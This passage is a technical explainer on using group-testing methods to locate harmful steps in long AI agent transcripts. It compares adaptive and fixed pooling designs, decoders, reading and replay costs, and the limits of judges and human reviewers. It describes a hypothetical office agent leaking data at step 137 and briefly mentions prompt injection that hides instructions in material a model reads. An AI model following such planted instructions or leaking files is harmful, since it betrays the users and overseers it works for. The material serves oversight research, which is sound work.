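| 129–512 | 3 | 129–192 | Positive | 6, finding step 137 | 8 |
| 138–512 | 2 | 138–265 | Negative | 0 | 9 |
| 266–512 | 2 | 266–329 | Positive | 6, finding step 300 | 16 |
| 301–512 | 1 | 301–428 | Negative | 0 | 17 |
| 429–512 | 1 | 429–492 | Positive | 6, finding step 451 | 24 |

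This search took 24 tests, one fewer than the counting bound of 25. That bound applies to the worst case, so a method that always finds the harmful steps can use fewer tests for some arrangements of them. Averaged over all arrangements, such a method needs at least 24.4 tests.

*An Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Competitive Group Testing* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives Hwang's guarantee as the counting bound, rounded up, plus *k* − 1, which is 27 tests for the example. A more exact formula is *k*(*a* + 2) + *p* − 1, where the first pool has 2ᵃ steps and *p* is *k* less than the number of whole pools of that size that fit in *n* − *k* + 1 steps. Here *a* is 7 and *p* is 0, so the search never needs more than 26 tests. The counting bound rounds up to 25, so the best possible method needs either 25 or 26 tests in the worst case.

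That is only one test fewer than repeated halving, which needs at most 27 when *k* is known. The advantage grows with the number of harmful steps. With 20 harmful steps among 512, repeated halving may take 180 tests and Hwang's method at most 129, while the counting bound is 119.

*Upper and Lower Bounds for Competitive Group Testing* (Scheidweiler and Triesch, 2020) credits Allemann with later reducing the excess over the bound from about one test per harmful step to about a quarter of a test per step, plus smaller terms. Those terms include a constant of 6.5, so for three harmful steps among 512, Allemann's guarantee is 32 tests, more than Hwang's.

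### When nobody knows how many steps are harmful

A flag doesn't come with a value of *k*, so an overseer can't follow Hwang's rule exactly. It can still use the main idea by fixing a pool size *m* in advance. Aldridge (2019), in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, analyses this version when *m* is a power of two. Each negative test clears *m* steps. Each positive test leads to one harmful step after a further log₂ *m* tests and, in the worst case, clears nothing. Apart from a few tests at the end, the maximum is

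(*n* − *k*) / *m* + (1 + log₂ *m*) *k*.

Larger pools clear more steps when they test negative but take longer to search when they test positive. With pools of 128, the overseer needs at most 28 tests in the example if the last few steps are also pooled (Aldridge's version tests them singly). That is two fewer than repeated halving, and the overseer doesn't need to know that *k* is three. If there were only one harmful step, the same pools could take 12 tests, compared with 10 for halving followed by a test of the remainder.

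The overseer could also guess *k*, run Hwang's method, and then check the guess. *Group Testing for COVID-19* (2020) suggests pooling all the samples that the search marked as uninfected for one last test. For the transcript, this would be a single test of the 509 steps not found to be harmful. A positive result would mean that the guess was too low.

Mathematicians have also bounded how many more tests a method needs when *k* is unknown. Scheidweiler and Triesch compare the number of tests a method uses with the number used by the best method that knows *k*, and look for the smallest ratio that holds for every *k*, ignoring a fixed number of extra tests. They reached a ratio of 1.452 and proved that no method can get below 1.31. Wu and colleagues have since lowered the ratio to 1.431.

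These ratios must hold even when a large share of the steps are harmful. The penalty is smaller when harmful steps are rare. Wu and colleagues describe a method that doesn't use *k* and needs *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) tests, plus roughly 2.7 per harmful step and some smaller terms. As *n* grows with *k* fixed, the ratio of its test count to the best method's approaches 1. In the example, though, it is only guaranteed to finish within 39 tests, so plain repeated halving is the better choice for a transcript of this size.

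### Adaptive capacity

Baldassini and colleagues compare methods across problems of different sizes by dividing log₂ C(*n*, *k*) by the number of tests. The result, called the rate, is the average number of bits the overseer learns per test. The table gives rates for the worst case of the 512-step example. Dorfman's pools have 13 steps here, close to the best size of √(*n*/*k*) that Aldridge and colleagues give.

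| Method | Uses *k*? | Most tests | Bits per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing singly | No | 512 | 0.05 |
| Dorfman's pools of 13 | To choose the pool size | 79 | 0.31 |
| Repeated halving after a flag | No | 30 | 0.81 |
| Pools of 128, then halving | No | 28 | 0.87 |
| Hwang's method | Yes | 26 | 0.94 |
| Counting bound | Not a method | 25 | 0.98 |

The capacity is the highest rate that any method can sustain as the problem grows. Baldassini and colleagues proved that it is exactly one bit per test for adaptive testing. An overseer with slightly more tests than the counting bound can always succeed, but one with a fixed percentage fewer will almost certainly fail if the problem is large enough.

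The first half of this result follows from their limit on the chance of success, and the second from Hwang's method. The counting bound is at least *k* log₂(*n*/*k*), and Hwang's method adds at most *k* tests, so the relative excess is at most 1 / log₂(*n*/*k*). This maximum falls slowly as harmful steps become rarer, from 13 percent when one step in 170 is harmful, as in the example, to 5 percent when one in a million is.

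Repeated halving doesn't reach capacity if the number of harmful steps grows with the transcript. It takes about *k* log₂ *n* tests, where *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) would be enough. If *k* grows like the square root of *n*, that is about twice as many tests as necessary. Aldridge and colleagues describe a simple remedy, dividing the transcript into *k* equal groups and using repeated halving in each. With 20 harmful steps among 512, this lowers the maximum from 200 tests to 140, counting the tests of the remainder in both cases.

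The capacity result assumes that *k* is known and that the share of harmful steps tends to zero as the transcript grows. Methods like the one Wu and colleagues describe reach the same rate when *k* is unknown. Correct verdicts matter more than knowing *k*, because if the judge had missed step 137 in the first pool, the overseer would have cleared steps 1 to 256 and never tested them again.

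## Choosing all the pools in advance, or in a few rounds

Hwang's method found the three harmful steps in the 512-step run with 24 tests, but the overseer had to see each result before choosing the next pool. If every test is a replay that takes ten minutes, the search takes four hours, no matter how many copies of the environment the overseer can run at once. With a non-adaptive design, the overseer chooses every pool in advance and runs all the replays at the same time.

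Fixed pools also let human reviewers divide up the work and judge each pool separately, without knowing the other answers. In a search by halves, a reviewer who has seen the earlier verdicts may know that steps 129 to 256 must contain something harmful, and may then find harm in an ordinary email. The same could happen to a language-model judge that has its earlier verdicts in its context.

The drawback is that an overseer who fixes the pools in advance can't use early verdicts to focus later tests on the stretch of the transcript that looks suspicious. The number of extra tests this requires depends on how the overseer designs the pools and interprets the verdicts.

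### The design matrix

The overseer can write a fixed set of pools as a design matrix, a table with one row per pool and one column per step. An entry is 1 if the step is in the pool and 0 otherwise. This matrix has six pools for a ten-step run in which steps 4 and 9 are harmful.

| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
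| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Positive |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Negative |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Negative |

Under the any-one rule, a pool is positive exactly when its row has a 1 in column 4 or column 9. The overseer knows the matrix and the verdicts, and has to work out which columns produced those verdicts. This is called decoding.

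### Pools that guarantee the right answer

Step 6 is in pools B and C, but B is positive because of step 4 and C because of step 9. The verdicts would be the same if step 6 were harmful too, so no decoding method can determine from them whether it is.

A disjunct matrix prevents this. A matrix is *k*-disjunct if, for any *k* steps and any other step, at least one pool contains the other step and none of the *k*. If at most *k* steps are harmful, every harmless step is therefore in at least one negative pool. The overseer clears every step in a negative pool, and the remaining steps are the harmful ones. The six-pool matrix is 1-disjunct because no two steps are in the same two pools. With it, the overseer is certain to identify a single harmful step, but not certain to identify both if there are two.

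For 512 steps with up to three harmful ones, 56 pools are enough. Aldridge and colleagues credit Kautz and Singleton with a construction based on Reed–Solomon codes. For this case, the construction works as follows.

1. Give each step its own quadratic formula, *a* + *bx* + *cx*², in a form of arithmetic that has only eight numbers. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 such formulas, one for each step.
2. Choose seven of the eight numbers as values of *x*.
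3. For each value, calculate every step's formula and pool the steps that give the same result. This makes eight pools of 64 steps.

Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of *x*, so any two steps share at most two pools. Three harmful steps can therefore make at most six of a harmless step's seven pools positive, so at least one pool is negative and clears it. If a fourth step were harmful, this guarantee would no longer hold. Harmful steps never appear in a negative pool, though, so the overseer would notice that at least four steps remained uncleared.

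The number of pools needed for the guarantee rises quickly with the number of harmful steps, *k*. A pool has a fair chance of being negative only if it holds about one in *k* of the steps. Each step must also be in more than *k* pools, or *k* harmful steps could make all of its pools positive. Meeting both requirements takes about *k*² pools. The general constructions that Aldridge and colleagues describe need on the order of *k*² log *n* pools, whereas adaptive search needs only about *k* log₂(*n*/*k*).

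They also cite a lower limit of about 0.864(*k* + 1)² pools, or *n* pools if that is fewer. With 20 harmful steps among 512, a disjunct design therefore needs at least 382 pools, compared with at most 129 tests for Hwang's method. With 24 or more harmful steps, no disjunct design uses fewer tests than judging all 512 steps one by one.

A weaker condition, separability, requires only that different sets of harmful steps produce different verdicts. It doesn't change how fast the required number of pools grows, and decoding may require searching through a huge number of possible sets.

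### Random pools, COMP and DD

Disjunct designs have to work for even the hardest set of harmful steps, but most sets are easier. If the overseer uses only six values of *x* in the construction above, there are 48 pools, and they are not guaranteed to clear every harmless step. But if the three harmful steps are at random positions, the negative pools still clear every harmless step at least 88 percent of the time.

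Most of the theory that allows a small chance of error uses random pools. In the simplest version, called a Bernoulli design, each step joins each pool independently with the same fixed probability. The best probability is roughly one in *k*, where *k* is the number of harmful steps, so a typical pool contains about one harmful step. Another version puts every step in about the same number of randomly chosen pools, so that no step is in too few.

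The simplest decoder is COMP, short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit. It clears every step that appears in a negative pool and declares the rest harmful. On the ten-step example, it works like this:

1. Pool E is negative, which clears steps 1, 3, 7 and 10.
2. Pool F is negative, which clears steps 2, 5 and 8.
3. Steps 4, 6 and 9 remain, and COMP declares all three harmful.

COMP is wrong about step 6. The other standard decoder, DD (definite defectives), starts with the same two clearances but then uses the positive pools as well:

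1. Pool A contains steps 1, 4 and 8. Since steps 1 and 8 are clear, step 4 must be harmful.
2. Pool D contains steps 5, 7 and 9. Since steps 5 and 7 are clear, step 9 must be harmful.
3. Pool B still has two uncleared steps, 4 and 6, and pool C has 6 and 9. Neither pool proves anything about step 6, so DD declares it harmless.

DD gets the right answer here because it assumes that a step is harmless unless a verdict proves otherwise, which is usually true when harm is rare. If step 6 had also been harmful, DD would have missed it. When the verdicts are correct, DD lists only harmful steps but may miss some. COMP lists every harmful step, possibly along with some harmless ones, so an overseer who has to recall every leaked file should check every step on COMP's list.

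A more thorough decoder looks for the smallest set of steps that explains all the verdicts, which in the example is steps 4 and 9. This search can take too much computation to be practical for long transcripts, but fast approximations exist. In simulations by Aldridge and colleagues with 10 defective items among 500, two of these approximations did almost as well as the exact search. DD was not much worse, and COMP was further behind.

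### How many fixed pools 512 steps need

In a Bernoulli design, a pool clears a given harmless step if it includes that step and leaves out all *k* harmful ones. The chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the probability that a given step is in the pool. The best choice of *p* makes this chance about 1/(*ek*), where *e* is about 2.718. The chance that a given harmless step is still uncleared after *T* pools is then about *e* to the power −*T*/(*ek*). There are nearly *n* harmless steps to clear, so COMP starts to succeed when *T* passes *ek* ln *n*.

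DD works even if a few harmless steps remain uncleared, so it needs fewer pools to clear the others. But every harmful step must also be the only uncleared step in at least one pool. The table gives the formulas from Aldridge and colleagues and the resulting values, rounded up, for 3 harmful steps among 512. In the formulas for DD, *M* is the larger of *k* ln(*n*/*k*) and *k* ln *k*.

| Decoder | How steps join pools | Number of tests | 512 steps, 3 harmful |
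|---|---|---|---|
| COMP | Bernoulli | *ek* ln *n* | 51 |
| COMP | About equally many pools per step | *k* ln *n* / (ln 2)² | 39 |
| DD | Bernoulli | *eM* | 42 |
| DD | About equally many pools per step | *M* / (ln 2)² | 33 |
| Best possible | Any fixed design | The larger of *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) and *k* ln *k* / (ln 2)² | 23 |

These figures are too optimistic for a 512-step transcript, because the formulas describe very large problems and leave out terms that still matter at this size. The last figure is below the counting bound of 25.

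A direct calculation for Bernoulli pools that hold a quarter of the steps on average gives more realistic numbers. With COMP, 83 pools are enough to keep the chance of a wrong answer below 5 percent, and with DD, fewer than 60 are enough. Random pools therefore have no advantage here over the 56 structured pools, which never give a wrong answer. With 20 harmful steps, the better formula for DD gives 135 tests. Even if the true number were twice that, it would be well below the 382 tests that a disjunct design needs.

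Without adaptivity, the overseer needs 56 tests in this example, about twice the 26 that Hwang's design needs. Both designs rely on knowing that at most three steps are harmful. A wrong guess about *k* makes random pools the wrong size, but the penalty for a moderate error is small. According to Aldridge and colleagues' formula for COMP, pools twice the best size raise the number of tests by about 36 percent, and pools half the best size by about 21 percent.

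Random pools are also worse if the overseer runs out of time. A search by halves finds step 137 after nine tests, so stopping early still gives a useful result. Aldridge and colleagues report that, in large problems, random designs in which half the verdicts are positive reveal almost all the defective items with slightly more than *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) tests, but almost none with slightly fewer, whatever the decoder.

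### When adaptivity makes no difference

Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal group testing*, proved exactly how many tests the best fixed design needs in the limit of large problems. They describe how common defective items are by an exponent *θ*, defined by *k* = *n* to the power *θ*. At *θ* = 0.5, for example, a million items include a thousand defective ones. The thresholds, above which a method can succeed and below which none can, are:

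- for adaptive search, *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) tests
- for fixed pools, the larger of *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) and *k* ln *k* / (ln 2)² tests

The thresholds are equal when *θ* is at most ln 2 / (1 + ln 2), about 0.41. Fixed pools then need no more tests than adaptive search, apart from a percentage that shrinks towards zero. Above 0.41 the gap widens, and at *θ* = 0.6 fixed pools need more than twice as many tests as adaptive search.

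The second term comes from harmful steps that are masked, meaning that every pool they are in also contains another harmful step. Declaring a masked step harmless would not contradict any verdict, so the decoder can't prove it is harmful. As harmful steps become more common, each one has to be in more pools to avoid being masked. An adaptive overseer can deal with masking by leaving known harmful steps out of later pools.

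For a 512-step transcript, an exponent of 0.41 corresponds to about 13 harmful steps. The example has three, well within the range where adaptivity should make no difference, yet fixed pools took about twice as many tests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a small chance of error and applies only as the transcript grows without limit.

The efficient method behind the theorem is also more elaborate than COMP or DD. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues arrange the items and tests in a ring of compartments. They put extra tests at the start so that the decoder can easily decode the first compartments and then use those results to help decode the next ones. Aldridge and colleagues know of no experiments with this method.

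### Two to four rounds

In the ten-step example, one more test, of step 6 alone, would have removed the only doubt. An overseer can plan for this by using fewer pools in the first round and then testing each uncleared step individually in a second.

For the 512-step run, the best version of this plan with the quadratic construction uses four values of *x*, which gives 32 pools. If the harmful steps are at random positions, an average of seven steps remain uncleared: the three harmful steps and four harmless ones. Testing these brings the average total to 39 tests. This plan always gives the right answer, even if there are more than three harmful steps, although the second round then takes longer.

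| Method | Rounds | Tests | Finds exactly the harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang's method | Up to 26 | At most 26 | Always, if *k* is known |
| Repeated halving after a flag | Up to 30 | At most 30 | Always |
| 32 structured pools, then single tests | 2 | 39 on average | Always |
| Dorfman's pools of 13 | 2 | At most 79 | Always |
| 48 structured pools | 1 | 48 | At least 88 percent of the time |
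| 56 structured pools | 1 | 56 | Always, if at most three are harmful |
| 83 Bernoulli pools with COMP | 1 | 83 | At least 95 percent of the time |

The second round saves 17 tests on average compared with the 56 fixed pools. Further rounds can save at most another dozen or so, since even a fully adaptive search needs at least 24.4 tests on average.

In large problems, two rounds are enough to remove the disadvantage of fixed pools. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved that a two-round method can match the adaptive threshold for every *θ* between 0 and 1, with a small chance of error. Aldridge and colleagues explain how such a method can work. The first round produces a list of suspects with a small share of false accusations and misses. In the second, the overseer tests each suspect singly to remove the false accusations, and at the same time uses a fixed design on the other items to find those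 the first round missed. Both parts of the second round need few tests compared with the first round.

An overseer who can't accept any chance of error needs more rounds to reach the same efficiency. Two rounds then yield at most 0.69 bits of information per test, while four rounds are enough for the full one bit. The four-round method, by Damaschke and Muhammad, works as follows:

1. Divide the items into cells so small that most contain nothing defective, and test each cell as one pool.
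2. In each positive cell, use a fixed set of pools to check whether it holds exactly one defective item and, if so, which one.
3. Merge the cells that hold more than one, and search them with a two-round method, which takes up the third and fourth rounds.

The overseer can also use a preliminary round to estimate *k* before choosing the size of the main pools. The overseer tests random pools ranging in size from a few steps to most of the transcript. As the pools get larger, the verdicts change from mostly negative to mostly positive, and the size at which this happens indicates how many steps are harmful. Aldridge and colleagues cite such a method that estimates *k* to within a chosen percentage, using a number of tests proportional to log *n*.

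### Random removal and regression

Researchers use a closely related method to find which parts of a language model's input affected a particular output. They remove random parts, measure how the output changes, and fit a regression. The random selections are the pools of a fixed design, but each test returns a number instead of a yes or no.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used this to trace a sentence written by a model back to the sentences in its source material. The procedure has three stages:

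1. Choose random subsets of the source sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each subset, calculate how likely the model would be to write the same output if it had only those sentences. Convert the probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and suit a regression better.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights show how much each sentence contributed.

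In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a source text of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. In tests on three collections of questions and news articles, with two models, using 32 subsets generally worked as well as or better than alternatives such as using the model's attention weights.

The experiment closest to a search for harm involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. When an attack succeeded, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the input more than 95 percent of the time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same regression to single tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

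This method would show which earlier parts of the transcript, such as the log of step 52, led the office agent to send the email at step 137. It looks for the causes of an action already known to be harmful, so it would not find step 300 or step 451. To search for harmful steps, the overseer could give a judge random selections of steps and fit the regression to the judge's verdicts.

Selections of half the steps would be a poor choice if the judge answers only yes or no. With three harmful steps, a random half that includes step 137 is always positive, but a half without it is still positive 75 percent of the time because of the other two. If each selection holds a fifth of the steps, the figures are 100 and 36 percent, so step 137 is much easier to identify. Larger selections could be useful if the judge scores the amount of harm, provided that its scores increase with each harmful step.

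Later work on agents has applied removal in other ways. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) first finds the important parts of an agent's history by tracking how the likelihood of the action changes as the history grows, then alters individual sentences within those parts. Shah includes an estimate of Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among interacting steps, and caps the number of reruns. Mahale compares removing steps to removing components of a neural network to study how it works, where the method of removal can change the conclusion.

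*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 1,300 transcripts for testing such methods. Each has a label for the one earlier component that best explains a chosen action, which may be harmful, ordinary or a refusal. Some of the harmful cases also have labels for the chain of components that led to the action. The team chose a single main cause because annotators would have been less consistent if they had marked a set of equal causes.

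One of their two reference methods removes each component in turn and measures the effect. This is also a fixed design, with one pool per component containing everything else. If several steps are harmful independently, the design fails completely under the any-one rule. In the 512-step run, removing any one step leaves at least two of the harmful steps (137, 300 and 451) in the pool, so all 512 verdicts are positive and the overseer learns nothing about which steps are harmful. Random pools that each contain a fifth of the steps avoid this, since about half of them contain none of the three.

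## What a test costs in reading, replay and human attention

A judge of transcripts has to read every step in a pool, so a pool of 100 steps takes about 100 times as long to read as a single step. The number of tests therefore doesn't show how much reading is needed. It is a good measure of cost for laboratory samples, because adding a sample to a pool costs little compared with running the test. *Beyond Costs*, a study of pooled coronavirus tests for nursing homes, reports that one hospital laboratory spent 55 cents per sample to set up a pool and $19 to test it. A pool of eight therefore cost $23.40, and eight more samples would have added only $4.40.

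Yeh, Wong and Zhou (2025), in *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments*, use a price formula that covers both cases. A test on a pool of *x* items costs

*q*₀ + *q*₁*x*,

where *q*₀ is the fixed cost of running a test and *q*₁ is the cost of each item in the pool. In their example, screening for chlamydia, *q*₁ is the cost of enrolling one person. If *q*₁ is zero, the cheapest design is the one with the fewest tests. For a language-model judge, *q*₀ covers the instructions, the header with the user's request and permissions, and the written verdict, while *q*₁ is the text of one step.

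### Reading the 200-step run

Suppose each of the 200 steps in the office run is 500 tokens long, so the transcript is 100,000 tokens, and only step 137 is harmful. The last column of the table adds a fixed 2,000 tokens per test, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Design | Verdicts | Steps read, with repeats | Transcript tokens read | Total with the fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tests, no context | 200 | 200 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
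| Dorfman's pools of five | 45 | 205 | 102,500 | 192,500 |
| Halving, no context | 8 | About 200 | 100,000 | 116,000 |
| Halving, whole transcript in view | 8 | 1,600 | 800,000 | 816,000 |
| 20 random half-size pools | 20 | About 2,000 | 1 million | 1.04 million |
| Single tests, each with all earlier steps | 200 | 20,100 | 10 million | 10.4 million |

Halving needs 8 verdicts instead of 200, but the judge reads about as much. The pools contain 100 steps, then 50, then 25 and so on, about 200 in total. No design can avoid this in the worst case. As long as every verdict is negative, the harm could be in any unread step, so the judge may have to read 199 steps before the overseer can be certain.

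On average, halving requires more reading than testing the steps one at a time, in order. An overseer who does the latter and stops at the harmful step reads about 100 steps on average, but needs about 100 verdicts. A good compromise is to test 25 steps at a time, in order, and search by halves inside the first positive pool. Averaged over all positions of the harmful step, this takes about 9 verdicts and 132 steps of reading, or 84,000 tokens with the fixed part, compared with 114,000 for halving from the start. To limit reading, the best first pool is much smaller than half the transcript.

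The savings are much larger when the judge needs context. If the judge tests each step separately and rereads all the earlier steps each time, it reads step 1 two hundred times and about 10 million tokens in total. With halving, the judge can read the whole transcript for each of the 8 verdicts and answer a question such as "Is anything in steps 101 to 150 harmful?" That takes 0.8 million tokens, or about 0.5 million if the judge reads only to the end of the pool.

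Many model providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of a recent prompt, which narrows this gap. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, single tests with context would cost the same as 1.1 million tokens at full price, and halving with the whole transcript in view would cost the same as 0.17 million. Random pools would benefit less, because each one leaves out different steps, starting near the beginning of the transcript.

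The twenty random pools take a lot of reading because each step appears in about ten of them. They leave less than one chance in 5,000 that a harmless step fits the verdicts as well as step 137 does, which is more certainty than most overseers need. Eight fixed pools are enough, but only if exactly one step is harmful. The overseer numbers the steps from 0 to 199 in binary and makes one pool for each digit, containing the steps with a 1 in that place. The verdicts then give the binary digits of the harmful step's number. These pools contain 732 steps in all, counting repeats, or 366,000 tokens.

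Pooling therefore reduces the number of verdicts, the fixed overhead and the repeated context, but it still requires a full pass through the transcript. The judge has already made one such pass to produce the flag, and could have named a step at the same time with a few extra tokens. A pooled search without context roughly doubles the reading, so it is worthwhile only if its answer is more accurate than the one the judge would have given in that first pass.

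### Limits on pool size

An overseer may have to keep pools small because the judge can read only a limited amount of text at once or because a reviewer has only an hour. *Fast Splitting Algorithms for Sparsity-Constrained and Noisy Group Testing* (2021) gives two similar reasons from blood testing: the limit on how many samples a machine accepts and the risk of dilution.

A cap on pool size raises the number of tests because small pools are usually negative, so each verdict gives the overseer less information. A pool of 20 steps out of 200 contains the harmful step one time in ten, and its verdict gives 0.47 bits on average, compared with one bit for a pool of 100. Finding one step among 200 takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, so fixed pools of 20 require at least 17 tests. Katona (1966), in *On separating systems of a finite set*, gave early bounds of this kind. Ahlswede, in *Ratewise-optimal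 non-sequential search strategies under constraints on the tests*, later proved that when the cap is a fixed share of the transcript, the information bound is accurate for very long transcripts, even if the cap applies only to the average pool size.

Exact numbers are available for a single harmful step. Benevides, Gerbner and colleagues (2015), in *Generalising separating families of fixed size*, restate a formula by Katona for adaptive search and a rule by Hosszu, Tapolcai and Wiener for fixed pools. For the 200-step run, they give these results:

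| Largest pool allowed | Most tests, adaptive | Tests, fixed pools | Steps read in fixed pools, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 732 (binary pools) |
| 50 | 9 | 11 | 520 |
| 25 | 12 | 18 | 408 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 378 |
| 10 | 23 | 37 | 361 |

Capping each test at 50 steps adds only one test to an adaptive search, but a cap of 10 nearly triples the number of tests. With fixed pools, a cap increases the number of tests but reduces the reading. *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing* (Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid to illustrate why. If the overseer arranges the 200 steps in 14 rows and 15 columns and pools each row and each column, the harmful step is where the positive row crosses the positive column. This takes 29 pools, and the judge reads each step twice.

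In the table's 20-pool design, the judge reads 189,000 tokens, less than a fifth of what the twenty random half-size pools require, for the same number of verdicts. Twenty pools form 190 different pairs, so 179 of the steps can each go into a different pair of pools. Another 20 steps go into one pool each, and the last step goes into none.

A fixed cap on pool size also makes the number of tests depend more on the length of the transcript. Doubling the office run to 400 steps adds only one test without a cap, but raises the maximum from 14 tests to 24 with a cap of 20 steps per pool. Aldridge and colleagues point out that with at most *ρ* steps per pool, any method needs about *n*/*ρ* tests to include each of *n* steps once. By Aldridge's formula for pools of a fixed size, the maximum for the 512-step run with three harmful steps is 28 tests with pools of 128, 34 with pools of 32 and 76 with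 pools of 8.

Capping pool size also increases the number of tests needed to guard against wrong verdicts. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for searches in which a limited number of answers may be false. For one harmful step among 200 and pools of at most 20, allowing for one false verdict raises the maximum number of tests from 14 to 24.

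### Replaying and resuming

The fixed overhead of a test is usually larger for a replay than for a reading. Suppose that preparing a fresh copy of the office environment takes two minutes and each recorded action takes three seconds. Replaying the 200 steps one at a time then takes almost seven hours, nearly all of it preparation, while halving takes 26 minutes.

However, those replays can leave out step 52, and step 137 leaks nothing without it. If every replay has to start from step 1, testing the steps one by one takes more than 23 hours, and halving takes about 68 minutes. Saved states remove most of this extra time. After a negative replay of steps 1 to 100, the program can save the environment's state and start the next replays from there. The whole search then executes only about 200 actions, as it would if replays left out the earlier steps.

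Saved states help little with random pools, because two random half-size pools match on only one step, on average, before they first differ. From then on, each replay needs its own copy of the environment.

If a program can easily check for the harm after every action, a single replay of the whole run, which takes about 12 minutes, finds the first harmful step without a search. Halving is useful when each check takes a lot of work, for instance when a judge has to inspect all the files and emails left at the end.

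Replaying recorded actions requires no calls to the agent's language model, but resuming the agent requires one for every new step, and the agent normally rereads its history each time. One continuation from step 100 to step 200 takes about 7.5 million tokens at full price. Ten continuations, the number Canale and Soulis used to score each repair, would take 75 million, 750 times as many as reading the transcript once. Ten from step 180 would take only about 19 million. Because token use depends on where the agent resumes as well as how many times, the middle of the transcript isn't necessarily the best place to start.

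A test's result can also affect how much computing time it takes. *Group Testing for Efficiently Sampling Hypergraphs When Tests Have Variable Costs* (2020) describes a power-system application in which positive tests take much more computing time than negative ones, and gives a separate limit on the number of positive tests. With agents, negative tests often take longer, because a continuation can stop as soon as the leak occurs but has to run to the end if there is no leak.

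### Human reviewers

At 250 words a minute, a person would need about five hours to read the office transcript. Reviewers in published studies spent much less time, although on different tasks and probably shorter runs. Annotators in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examines errors in multi-agent industrial workflows, took 8 to 12 minutes per transcript. Annotators in *Counsel* (2026) checked errors that a model had already marked, and took about 20 minutes for customer-service runs and 30 for data-science coding.

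People remember what they have read, so a single reviewer doesn't have to reread the context for every pool. If several reviewers split the pools, each needs to read the context. Even without that reading, twenty reviewers who each read one random half-size pool would need two and a half hours each, or 50 hours in total. Eight reviewers who each read a different stretch of 25 steps would need under 40 minutes each, or five hours in total, but they would be more likely to miss harm that depends on something in another reviewer's stretch.

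How well reviewers agree depends on the question. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether computer-using agents had fully completed their tasks. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.88. These verdicts covered whole transcripts, but task completion is easier to define than harm.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, looked at risk instead. Three reviewer personalities, played by language models, sorted 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately difficult, into safe, needing approval and blocked. Their kappa was 0.52. The most pragmatic called 87 actions safe and the most cautious only 45. The kappa doesn't measure agreement between people, but the results show how much verdicts can depend on a reviewer's tolerance for risk. This is a problem for a search that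 combines verdicts from several reviewers as if they came from one test.

Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, and each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When that decline started after 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64 percent of the actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Turan chose this fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, so the result shows what could happen if fatigue works this way.

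If it did, a reviewer testing the office run one step at a time would have only a 20 percent chance of noticing the leak by step 137, whereas one searching by halves would give all 8 verdicts before tiring. But this comparison counts a verdict on 100 steps as one review. If reading rather than deciding causes the fatigue, halving loses this advantage, since both reviewers read up to 200 steps. None of these studies separates the effect of reading from that of deciding.

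Experiments show that people overlook errors in agents' records. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when shown a detailed log of an agent's steps. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault. Smaller pools might focus a reviewer's attention, but a reviewer who doesn't know what to check could miss step 137 in a pool of any size.

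A person who notices harm can usually point to the step. McMorrow, Karamchandani and Jaggi (2026), in *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing*, study tests that similarly return the first defective item in the pool's order instead of a yes or no. Thirteen such tests on randomly shuffled pools are enough to find three defective items with 95 percent certainty, however large the collection. Shuffling a transcript would make it unreadable, but a reviewer can read in the original order, report the first harmful step and continue from the next one. For the 512-step run, this takes one pass through the transcript and four reports, including a final "nothing more".

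## How the share of harmful steps changes the best design

In the examples so far, harm was rare, at one step in 200 or three in 512, so a single negative verdict could clear a large part of the transcript. As harmful steps become more common, pools have to shrink to have a fair chance of testing negative, and beyond a certain prevalence no design beats testing the steps one at a time. The figures in this section count the number of tests, not the amount of text read, and assume that every verdict is correct.

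### Dorfman's formula

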